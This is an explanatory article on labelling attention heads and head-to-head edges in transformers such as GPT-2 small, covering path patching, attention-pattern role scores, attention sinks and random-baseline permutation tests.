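# Labelling attention heads and the edges between them: path patching, role scores and random baselines

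## Attention heads, the edges between them and the four roles

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks carry out, have named some of these heads after what they appear to do, such as previous-token heads, duplicate-token heads and induction heads. They have also described circuits, in which one head relies on information from another.

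Each such name is a claim about a mechanism and can be wrong. To check it, researchers need a way to measure what passes from one head to another, a rule for turning that measurement into a label, and an estimate of how often chance alone would produce the same result. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It is small by current standards, but several groups have examined the same heads in it by different methods, so their labels can be compared.

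### The residual stream

GPT-2 small keeps one vector of 768 numbers at each token position. It starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position in the text. The later components, which are attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), each add a vector to it. An MLP uses only the vector at the position it adds to. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers use and that does no processing itself.

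In the notation of Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the vector that a layer receives at position $i$ is exactly

$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

where $t_i$ is the token, $c$ runs over all components in earlier layers, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that component $c$ added. In this vocabulary "writing" means adding a vector to the stream and "reading" means multiplying the stream by a matrix. Because reading is linear, a component's response to the total equals the sum of its responses to the separate terms, so researchers can ask how much of a head's input came from one particular earlier head. There is one complication. The model rescales the stream before each reading (layer normalisation), so the split is exact only for a fixed scale.

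Two heads can share the residual stream without interacting. Each head in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to the 768-dimensional stream through subspaces of only 64 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap. What a head writes stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so a head can pass information to another head several layers later.

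### What one head computes

Consider a head at work at position $i$, the destination. It goes through five steps:

1. It multiplies the stream at $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query $q_i$, a vector of 64 numbers.
2. It multiplies the stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key $k_j$ for each.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, as a score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.
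4. It multiplies the stream at every position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value $v_j$, and averages the values using the attention weights.
5. It multiplies that average by a matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to 768 numbers, and adds the result to the stream at $i$.

Two products summarise all four matrices. The query-key matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ settles where the head attends, since the score between two positions is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ up to the constant. The output-value matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ settles what the head writes, since its output at $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$. (GPT-2 also adds learned constants, or biases, to its queries, keys and values. These formulas leave them out, though they matter for attention sinks.)

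Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the two matrices separately. They imagine running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and the output-value matrices alone determine how each attended token affects the prediction.

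### Three ways in, and 28,512 edges

An earlier head, the sender, can influence a later head, the receiver, through the receiver's query, key or value input. Each of these connections is an edge. Elhage and colleagues call the three kinds of influence Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition.

- A query edge carries what the sender wrote at the destination position. It changes what the receiver matches against.
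- A key edge carries what the sender wrote at a source position, and changes how strongly the receiver attends to that position.
- A value edge also carries what the sender wrote at a source position, but it leaves the attention weights alone and changes the content that the receiver moves.

Because the stream is a sum, a key edge contributes a separate term to the receiver's score. For position $j$, sender $s$ contributes $x_i^\top W_{QK}^{r}\, \Delta_s(j)$, where the superscript $r$ marks the receiver's matrix. If this matrix maps the sender's output to zero, the term is zero and the edge does not affect the score.

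GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Heads in the same layer cannot feed one another, because they all read the residual stream before any of them has added to it. There are 66 combinations of an earlier and a later layer, each with 12 × 12 pairs of heads, which makes 9,504 ordered pairs. Each receiver has three inputs, so the architecture allows 28,512 edges, and Wang screens all of them. His map, computed from the weights alone, ranks the edges by how well sender and receiver are aligned. He notes that it shows which connections the weights permit, not what passes between heads on any given text.

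Researchers usually write a head as its layer and number, both counted from zero, so 4.11 is the twelfth head of the fifth layer. Head 4.11 can send to 84 heads in later layers and therefore has 252 outgoing edges. Head 5.5 can receive from 60 heads in earlier layers and has 180 incoming edges.

### The four roles on one sequence

An example text has six tokens: a start marker at position 1, followed by A, B, C, D and A at positions 2 to 6. The model is about to predict the token after the second A. Heads in the four roles differ in which earlier position they attend to from position 6.

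| Role | From position 6, attention goes to | What the output should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 5 (D), the token just before | Information about D, now available at position 6 |
| Duplicate-token head | 2 (A), the earlier copy of the same token | A signal that A has occurred before, and where |
| Induction head | 3 (B), the token after the earlier copy | A higher score for B as the next token |
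| Attention sink | 1, the start marker | Little or nothing that the task needs |

The same attention patterns appear in ordinary sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the second "John", the heads it labels duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while those it labels induction heads attend to the word after it, "went".

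The sink is the token that receives the attention, so a head can show sink behaviour but cannot itself be a sink. Sink behaviour is very common. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens, and measured the share of attention that tokens in the second half gave to the first position. This share averaged 0.563 over all heads in the fourth to eleventh of the twelve layers. It depends mainly on the position, not the word there. Blanking out the first token's embedding left the share at 0.561, whereas giving the first position the positional vector of the second reduced it to 0.017.

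A head's role can also change from one text to another. Elhage and colleagues observed that the induction heads in their small models attend to the start token whenever the current token has no earlier copy. This makes an induction head hard to tell from any other head with a sink when the text has no repetition.

### Why induction takes two heads

In the six-token example, an induction head at position 6 has to find position 3, which is distinguished by the A just before it. In a one-layer model, the key at position 3 depends only on the token there, B, and on the position number. The key contains no information about the A, so no query can match on it. An earlier layer has to move that information to position 3 first.

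At position 3, a previous-token head attends to position 2 and writes a vector computed from A, which marks B's position as preceded by A. In a later layer, the induction head at position 6 forms a query from the current token, A. This query matches the marked key at position 3, so the head attends there, and its output-value matrix turns B's content into a higher score for B. This depends on a key edge from the previous-token head to the induction head.

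Substituting the sender's output into the earlier formula gives the condition that the weights must meet. If the sender $s$ puts nearly all its attention at position 3 on position 2, then $\Delta_s(3)$ is roughly $W_{OV}^{s}\, x_2$, and the receiver's score for position 3 contains the term

$$x_6^\top\, W_{QK}^{r}\, W_{OV}^{s}\, x_2$$

Both $x_6$ and $x_2$ hold an A, so the product of the two matrices has to give a high score when any token is paired with itself. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model by expressing the product in terms of tokens and looking at its eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that groups of tokens match themselves, and a random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive. They considered whether the test was circular, since they had first noticed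 these heads because of their large K-composition, but answered that a large product need not have positive eigenvalues.

Real models depart from this minimal design. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the code behind their diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. In models with position vectors in the residual stream, such as GPT-2, an earlier head can in principle produce the same result by acting on the query instead. Wang and colleagues looked for senders acting on the queries of the induction heads in their circuit and found no significant effect.

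In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) conceded that the first paper had been somewhat vague about what counts as an induction head. They defined it by behaviour instead of mechanism. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score. The tokens must be random because one-layer models already do a cruder kind of copying, attending back to any word that would plausibly come next. In a random sequence no word is more plausible than another, so only the repetition can guide the head. A head can pass this test even if no one has identified its sender, so the behavioural label does not by itself establish the two-head circuit.

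### Attending, writing and being of use

A label such as "induction head" tends to combine three claims that need separate evidence: where the head attends, what it writes, and whether the model's output depends on the head.

A head can attend strongly to a position and still write little to the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examines a head in Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. At other times it attends to the start token, which has the smallest value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the stream. The paper calls this an approximate no-op. Elhage and colleagues addressed the same problem by multiplying each weight in their attention patterns by the length of the value vector, which shows how much a head moves from each position.

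A head's attention pattern also doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers the score of the token it attends to. In the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found three heads that attend to names and raise the score of the name they attend to. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, attend in the same way but lower it. Anyone labelling heads by attention pattern alone would have given all five the same label.

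Even when a head's attention and output both fit its label, the model may use the output for something else. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass both parts of the behavioural test for induction on random tokens. In the Mary and John task, however, Wang and colleagues found that later heads use the output of these two heads as a pointer to the position of the first "John" rather than as a prediction of the next word. They did not establish how this works.

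### Labels for heads and labels for edges

"Head 4.11 is a previous-token head" describes one unit. "Head 4.11 sends head 5.5, through its keys, information about which token came before" describes an edge. The second statement is stronger because it includes the receiver, the input and what the information is used for. Elhage and colleagues argue that anyone who missed the edge into the keys would totally misunderstand the role of the previous-token head. Its attention pattern shows only that it attends one token back, and its purpose becomes clear only from the receiver.

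The key edge from 4.11 to 5.5 is the running example from here on because several lines of work bear on it. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces what one head passes to another and measures the change in the output. They identified 4.11 and 2.2 as the two main heads acting through the keys of the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. In Wang's map of the weights, 4.11 is the top-ranked key sender into all five induction heads he considers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) breaks head outputs into learned features and labels heads by what those features respond to. It also lists 5.5 as an induction head.

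Studies do not always agree on which heads have a role. Wang and colleagues name heads 0.1 and 3.0 as duplicate-token heads, with 0.10 as a less clear-cut case. The sparse-autoencoder study gives that label to 0.5, based on nine of its ten features, and describes the top features of 0.1 as variants of the word "of". Both descriptions of 0.1 could be true, since a head may do different things on random tokens and on ordinary text, but a single label can't show this difference.

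Labels also need a comparison with chance. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that heads form a continuum on their two tests, with a clear subset scoring "much greater than random chance". At position 6 of the example, a head that spreads its attention evenly puts a sixth of it on position 3. The average head in the middle layers of GPT-2 small gives more than half its attention to the first token, so that pattern does not set a head apart. With 28,512 edges to search, a threshold that a random edge passes one time in twenty would yield about 1,400 edges by chance alone.

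The same doubt applies to the running example. Head 4.11 ranks first among the 60 possible key senders into 5.5, but some head has to rank first, so this proves little on its own. Head 4.11 also ranks first for all five induction heads and is one of the two heads with the strongest previous-token attention on random text, which is harder to attribute to luck. But 4.11 might align well with the keys of most later heads, whatever their role, and a suitable baseline would have to rule that out.

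## Evidence from attention patterns

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to obtain about a head's role. A single run of the model gives them for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and each of the four roles implies high weights in a different place. The weights show only where a head attends, not what it writes or whether the model's output depends on it.

### The repeated-random-token test

A researcher draws $T$ tokens at random, repeats them in the same order, and puts a start token in front. Counting the start token as position 0 (the six-token example earlier counted from 1), the first block fills positions 1 to $T$ and the second block fills positions $T+1$ to $2T$. Every token in the second block therefore has a copy exactly $T$ positions earlier. If $A[t, j]$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $j$, each role has its own score:

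| Score | Weight to average | What stands at that position |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | $A[t,\ t-1]$ | The token just before |
| Duplicate-token | $A[t,\ t-T]$ | The earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction | $A[t,\ t-T+1]$ | The token after that copy |
| Sink | $A[t,\ 0]$ | The start token |

The researcher averages each weight over all positions $t$ in the second block, and usually over many random sequences.

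With $T = 50$, position 73 holds the same token as position 23. From position 73, a previous-token head attends to position 72, a duplicate-token head to 23, and an induction head to 24, which holds the token that the model should predict next. A head with uniform attention gives each of positions 0 to 73 a weight of 1/74, or 0.0135. Across the second block this weight falls from 1/52 to 1/101 and averages about 0.014, so uniform attention scores about 0.014 on all four measures. A head with an induction score of 0.60 puts more than 40 times that weight on the right token.

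Uniform attention scores close to $(\ln 2)/T$, so its score is higher for shorter blocks. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) uses blocks of only eight items to check the heads of a small model trained on a copying task. Uniform attention would score about 0.083 there, six times the value for $T = 50$. The model's attention patterns are still clear. On a plot with one row per destination and one column per source, attention in the first layer lies along the diagonal one step below the main one, and attention in the next layer lies seven steps below, where the induction targets are.

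Both heads in the running example, 4.11 and 5.5, pass this test in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that 5.5 and 6.9 are among the five heads with the highest induction scores. They also measured copying by comparing each head's output with the embedding of the token that should come next. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the 20 that contributed most to the prediction, which is a less selective result because 20 heads are 14% of the model. None of these scores measures whether 5.5 uses 4.11's output.

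The test has changed since Olsson and colleagues introduced it in 2022. They repeated a block of 25 tokens four times rather than twice, and measured previous-token attention on ordinary training text. Each token in the last of four blocks has three earlier copies instead of one, so a researcher has to decide whether attention to any of them counts.

### What random tokens rule out, and what they miss

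Ordinary text can raise a head's previous-token score even if the head has no general tendency to attend one token back. For example, a head that links the two halves of common names attends from "York" to "New", which is one token back. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, therefore compute previous-token scores on tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, which removes all information specific to particular tokens.

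Even on random tokens, a head can get a high induction score without doing induction. If $T$ is always 50, a head that always attends 49 positions back, regardless of the text, will get a perfect score. Song and colleagues avoid this in their induction score by placing the same segment twice among random filler tokens, with a gap that varies between sequences. A head that relies on a fixed distance then misses most of its targets.

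The choice of random tokens also matters, because a model may behave oddly on tokens that rarely appeared in its training data. Olsson and colleagues left out the most and least common tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) instead shuffles the tokens of a random document from the Pile, a large public collection of text. This keeps the token frequencies realistic while destroying their order. But a common token can then appear several times in a block, so its occurrences in the second block no longer have a single earlier copy.

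The larger drawback is that a random sequence contains little that most heads respond to. A head that responds to apostrophes, line breaks or the subject of a sentence may appear inactive throughout the test. A high induction score on random tokens shows that the head can match and follow a repetition when no other cues are available, but not how often it does so in real text. Some researchers therefore compute the same scores on ordinary text or on the prompts of the task they are studying.

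### From a score to a label

Heads form a continuum, so labelling them requires a cut-off. Song and colleagues rank the heads and select those at the top instead of using a fixed cut-off.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an induction head if it exceeds the model's 95th percentile both for attention to the induction target and for copying. The copying score compares the head's effect on the right token with its effect on 512 random tokens that do not occur in the sequence. Seven heads passed both tests. None of them was among the ten "opinion heads" that the tests were meant to distinguish from induction heads. About 51 of the model's 1,024 heads exceed each cut-off by construction, so a percentile within one model is not a p-value. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would still pass both tests.

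Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use fixed thresholds. They studied five Pythia models, an open family of language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has the form A B C D … A B C, and the model has to predict D. The procedure for labelling a head is:

1. Measure how much attention the last position gives to the token before it, to the start token, and to the earlier copy of the current token. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the last of these the induction score.
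2. Divide each value by its threshold: 0.20 for previous-token, 0.30 for sink and 0.15 for induction.
3. If the largest result is above 1 and at least 1.5 times the next largest, assign that role.
4. If no role dominates, look at how widely the head spreads its attention. A head with an entropy of at least 3 bits, which is as spread out as an even split over eight tokens, counts as "diffuse". A more concentrated head gets its highest-scoring role if that passes the threshold, and otherwise also counts as diffuse.

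The margin in step 3 can decide the label. Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the start token and 0.18 on the earlier copy. Dividing these scores by their thresholds gives 2.0 and 1.2, so the head is labelled a sink head, although its induction score also passes. A head with 0.40 on the start token and 0.35 on the earlier copy gets 1.33 and 2.33, so it is labelled an induction head, although the start token receives more attention.

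These thresholds are conventions and do not carry over to other tests. The prompts have 22 positions, so uniform attention gives each position 0.045, and the induction threshold of 0.15 is about three times that. In the test with $T = 50$, the same threshold would be 11 times the uniform value. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that halving or doubling their thresholds changes between 7% and 35% of the labels. Across repeated draws of the prompts, 77% to 87% of heads keep the same label.

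### One position under three names

Bayat Makou and colleagues score attention to the earlier copy of the current token as induction, while Wang and colleagues associate it with duplicate-token heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) calls it "anti-induction", because a head attending there might retrieve information about the token to the left of that copy and so copy the sequence backwards. The attention weight alone cannot distinguish such a head from one that only registers the repetition.

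| Position | Names in use |
|---|---|
| $t-T$, the earlier copy | Duplicate-token (Wang and colleagues); induction (Bayat Makou and colleagues); anti-induction (*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*) |
| $t-T+1$, the token after it | Induction (Wang and colleagues, Song and colleagues); prefix matching (Olsson and colleagues); next-token matching (Feucht and colleagues); target attention (Bayat Makou and colleagues) |

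Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge the difference and repeat their classification with the usual position. The two versions agree for 86.9% of the 1,088 heads. This offers limited reassurance, because about nine heads in ten are sinks or diffuse under their criterion, and most of those get the same label whichever position counts as induction. Their percentages imply that about 27 heads are labelled induction in the first version, whereas 100 heads show the usual induction pattern, with attention to the answer position above the 0.15 threshold.

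The clash can also make a low score misleading. The average "induction score" in these models is only 0.027 to 0.055, even though the task is induction. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that the heads doing the copying attend to the next position along, which this score does not count. Anyone comparing induction scores from two papers has to check first that they use the same formula.

### Why attention needs somewhere to go

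Softmax weights sum to one, so a head must distribute a full unit of attention even when no earlier token matches its query. It can keep its output small by putting most of that attention on a token with a small value vector, such as an attention sink.

The same head can attend mostly to the start token from one position and mostly to a matching token from another. The start token acts as a sink, and a match must score higher than it to draw most of the attention. Suppose that a head has 100 positions available, and that the start token scores 8 and the other 99 score 0. The start token then receives $e^8/(e^8+99)$, or 97% of the attention. If one of the other tokens is a match and scores 12 instead, it receives 98%, and the start token's share falls below 2%.

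Induction heads attend to the start token when nothing repeats, as in the first block of the repeated-random-token test. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, used the same situation in a training task, where two-layer models read random tokens followed by a pair that an induction head can complete. They call a head a sink head if, at the random positions, it gives more than 90% of its attention to the first token. By this definition, a working induction head can also be a sink head.

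The four formulas cover only the second block, but also measuring $A[t, 0]$ in the first block helps to distinguish the cases. An induction head should have a high sink score in the first block and a much lower one in the second. If the score is high in both, the head has not responded to the repetition, but it may still become active on other text, as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does.

How many heads count as sink heads depends on the threshold. Using a threshold of 0.30, Bayat Makou and colleagues label 35% of heads as sink heads in their smallest model and 67% in their largest. The average head in the middle layers of GPT-2 small would pass that threshold but not the 0.90 threshold used by Varre and colleagues.

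*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. It defined sinks broadly, to include the first 64 positions, line breaks and any token that received more than 5% of the attention in the passage. These sinks received 60% of all attention, and 84% in layer 2, but the median head put 90% or more of its attention on them at only 3.8% of positions. Many heads therefore divide their attention between sinks and content, so describing a head as switching on and off is incomplete.

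Oskin also tested whether the attention on sinks is unneeded. At the two layers he tried, he redistributed a head's attention from sinks evenly over the last 64 tokens. This harmed the model's predictions more than removing the head did.

### Competing accounts of why sinks form

Researchers disagree about why sinks arise in training. In their review of earlier work, Varre and colleagues describe several explanations:

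- Heads use a sink to turn themselves off, or to add a constant vector to the stream that the architecture gives them no other way to add. Very large activations at the sink token may serve as this built-in bias.
- Softmax normalisation forces the head to place its attention somewhere.
- Sinks limit how much information mixes between positions, which would otherwise make the representations of different tokens too similar. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* takes this view.
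- Sinks help the model to group the representations of its input tokens into clusters.

Varre and colleagues object that a head which needs a constant output has no reason to get it from one token. An even spread over many tokens could produce the same vector. They propose that training itself favours the concentrated solution, and they study this in a simplified head. Let $s_i$ be the attention on token $i$, and let $u_i$ be the amount by which that token's value vector points in the direction that reduces the loss. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the score $a_i$ from which softmax computes the attention changes as

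$$\dot a_i \propto s_i\Big(u_i - \sum_k s_k u_k\Big), \qquad \dot u_i \propto s_i$$

A token whose value is more useful than the weighted average gains attention. More attention makes its value improve faster, which brings it still more attention. For a classification loss, Varre and colleagues prove that all the attention ends up on the token that was ahead at the start. For squared error, the loss reaches its minimum before attention has fully concentrated.

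Their experiments support the same conclusion. In the two-layer models, attention functions that keep the weights positive and normalise them produced more sink heads than those that do not. They also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched settings and computing budgets, one using softmax attention and the other unnormalised sigmoid attention. Attention was much more concentrated in the softmax model. That comparison measured the share of attention going to whichever token scored highest, so it is evidence about concentration in general, not specifically about the first token.

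The theory explains why one token comes to dominate better than it explains which token does. Its proof for sinks assumes starting values that put the same token ahead at every position. In GPT-2 small, Ran-Milo and colleagues trace the choice of token to the positional vector of the first position. The accounts are partly compatible, since a pattern that training produces for one reason may later serve another purpose. For labelling, the main consequence is that a high sink score does not show whether or how the sink helps the model.

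### Discounting attention that moves little

Since attention to a sink often carries little content, several researchers adjust for it before labelling. Feucht and colleagues multiply each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

$$\tilde A[t,j] = \frac{A[t,j]\,\lVert v_j\rVert}{\sum_k A[t,k]\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the start token, 0.15 on the induction target and 0.05 on other tokens. If the start token's value vector is a tenth as long as the others, multiplying each attention weight by the relative length of the value vector gives 0.08, 0.15 and 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, the induction target has 0.54 and the start token 0.29. The weighted pattern therefore suggests an induction head, although the raw pattern suggests a sink head.

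A drawback of rescaling is that it hides how much a head writes. Suppose a head puts 0.99 of its attention on a start token whose value vector is a hundredth as long as the others, and the remaining 0.01 on the induction target. The products of attention and vector length are almost equal, so the induction score is about 0.50 even though the head writes almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues' version keeps that information by leaving out the rescaling. Reporting the raw sink score next to the weighted scores also keeps it.

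Sinks can also dominate a ranking based on interventions. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models at successive stages of training. For a given text, they took the first checkpoint that completed it correctly and the checkpoint just before that. They then patched the later checkpoint's attention pattern into the earlier checkpoint, one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. Many of the heads with the largest effects were sink-like.

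Baherwani and colleagues wanted to study heads with interpretable patterns, so they removed attention sinks. They first considered dropping every head whose largest weight was on position 0 at all positions, but this missed heads that were still becoming sinks. They instead dropped any head whose attention to position 0 rose at every position between the two versions. Their figures for chance overlap in seven training runs of the 410-million-parameter model imply that roughly 120 to 270 of its 384 heads remained.

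The heads excluded from the ranking had passed a causal test, because changing their attention patterns changed the output. Excluding them limits the ranking to the heads of interest, but it doesn't show that sink behaviour is unimportant to the model.

### Heads with more than one role

Oskin's measurements suggest that heads in Mistral-7B rarely have the one main job that a label implies, at least on ordinary prose. At each of 102,400 positions, he assigned each head's attention to one of twelve operations according to where the attended token was. These operations include attending to the current token, the previous token, a band such as 17 to 64 tokens back, an earlier copy of the current token, and the token after that copy. He counted attention sinks separately and excluded them when calculating each operation's share.

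For the median head, the largest operation accounted for 23% of the remaining attention. Oskin classed one of the 1,024 heads as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. Previous-token attention was the largest operation for 214 heads, but it made up only 8.1% of non-sink attention overall, and the two induction operations together made up 3.4%. When he merged the twelve operations into four broad families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure, all of them local. The result therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the operations.

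The count also makes heads that act only under certain conditions look mixed. An induction head can perform induction only where something repeats. At every other position, any attention it doesn't put on a sink counts towards some other operation. Oskin's result is therefore good evidence that few heads do the same thing everywhere, but weaker evidence that a head has no distinct behaviour at the positions where that behaviour applies.

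Some heads do several unrelated things. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting heads across a broad sample of text and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One early-layer head was already known to attend from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line width. On the wider sample, it also attended between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1". Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not been able to see in the attention patterns.

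Small models also have heads with more than one role. In one four-layer attention-only model, head 1.4 acts as an induction head in some contexts and as a rough previous-token head in others. In code, it can also attend from an indented line to a more deeply indented one.

Sampling a broad range of texts can also widen a head's label. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had linked to choosing the answer to a multiple-choice question. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In the examples they examined, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant, whether in a quiz, a dialogue or a classification task. Their best guess is that the head has a single general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced and had only a handful of examples.

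### Matches that token positions miss

All four scores depend on token identity and distance, so an induction head that matches on meaning or sound can score low while doing much the same job. Luger and colleagues describe one that responds to rhyme. From "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. They broke its attention score down into learned features and found that a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head attended to a line break and raised the score of a line break, as a literal induction head would.

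They call this fuzzy induction. Other heads matched words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Literal induction was common in early layers, and the fuzzier kinds appeared in the middle layers. Luger and colleagues compute their induction score on ordinary text instead of random strings, which does not solve the problem because the score still counts only exact token matches.

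Feucht and colleagues found that the standard test also misses concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words that span several tokens, because the test's random tokens don't form such words. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, a token-level induction head attends to "window", while a concept-level induction head attends to "ane", the last token, where the model tends to store the meaning of the whole word.

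They therefore added a score for attention to the last token of a repeated word or name. They compared this score and the ordinary induction score with a causal measure, the rise in the probability of the right token when they restored one head's output from an intact prompt. In Llama-2-7b, the ordinary induction score correlated at 0.63 with the causal effect on copying random tokens, and the new score correlated at 0.44 with the effect on copying words. Attention patterns are thus a useful but far from complete guide to what a head contributes. The two kinds of head also overlap. Head 13.23, which copies words, has an ordinary induction score of 0.20, above a threshold of 0.15.

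The attended token can even be irrelevant in itself. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends between places that do not belong together. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head attended to "a" because an earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". The later head's keys picked up those features. The later head's attention pattern showed the attention to "a", but not the key edge from the earlier head that caused it.

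## How a random baseline is built and what it can show

The thresholds that researchers apply to attention scores are mostly conventions, or percentiles within a single model. A random baseline gives a threshold a firmer footing, because it estimates how large the same score would be if the head or edge did not have the claimed role. Building one takes five steps:

1. Choose a measurement, such as a head's induction score or the change in output from patching an edge.
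2. State the null hypothesis, which is the claim that chance or some uninteresting property of the model explains the value.
3. Randomise one thing so that the null hypothesis becomes true, and keep everything else as it was.
4. Repeat the whole measurement on the randomised version, including any search for the best head, and do this $R$ times.
5. Count how many of the random values are at least as large as the real one.

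*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) tests a head in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, because earlier researchers had linked this head to pictures of animals. The null hypothesis is that the head's responses have the same distribution whether or not an image contains an animal. If so, the labels "animal" and "no animal" are interchangeable, and a researcher could repeatedly shuffle them among the images and measure the difference between the two groups each time. If the difference with the real labels were larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, that would count against the null hypothesis. It would not prove that the head detects animals, since pictures of animals also tend to have different backgrounds and textures.

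### From draws to a p-value

If $b$ of the $R$ random values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a value at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the label is wrong.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why both ones belong in the formula. Under the null hypothesis the real value is another draw, so it is equally likely to take any of the $R+1$ places in the ranking. It comes first with probability $1/(R+1)$, which is therefore the smallest p-value that $R$ draws can give. This minimum is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.004 for 250, however extreme the real value is.

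Many researchers in genomics had used $b/R$ instead, which can be exactly zero. With 20 draws, $b/R$ is at or below 0.05 when $b$ is 0 or 1. Under the null hypothesis, that happens two times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, almost double the intended rate. With the corrected formula, only $b = 0$ meets the threshold, which happens 4.8% of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the random rearrangements are all distinct, and points out that adding the ones amounts to counting the real arrangement as one of the draws.

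### Five things to randomise

| Randomised | Held fixed | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | The trained model and the positions measured | The feature of the text that defines the role makes no difference |
| Weights | The architecture and the input text | The architecture and the text produce the value without any training |
| Choice of heads | The trained model and the number of heads per layer | Any heads from the same layers would do as well |
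| Pairing of senders with receivers | The weights of every head | The two heads match no better than they match other partners |
| Role labels | The heads and their measurements | The label is unrelated to the measurement |

In the repeated-random-token test, a researcher can randomise the input by filling the second block with fresh random tokens, then measure attention at the same positions. An induction head's score should drop sharply, while a head that always attends 49 tokens back keeps its score, which shows that it isn't responding to the repetition.

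Another baseline shuffles the attention weights instead of the text. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) does this to test whether a token gives unusual attention to a prefix placed before the prompt. The shuffle leaves in place the weight on the first token, which is the attention sink, and the weight the token gives itself. If the sink's large weight were shuffled too, it would land on the prefix in some draws and raise the baseline for reasons unrelated to the prefix.

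A label can fit an attention head far better than chance without distinguishing it from other heads. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) compares each attention pattern with several templates and labels it with the best match. Some template always matches best, even if none fits well, so the comparison needs a baseline. The chosen template's score (lower is better) was about a tenth of its level under random permutations. But 69% of the head-prompt combinations in GPT-2 received the same label, the "arrowhead" shape of an attention sink.

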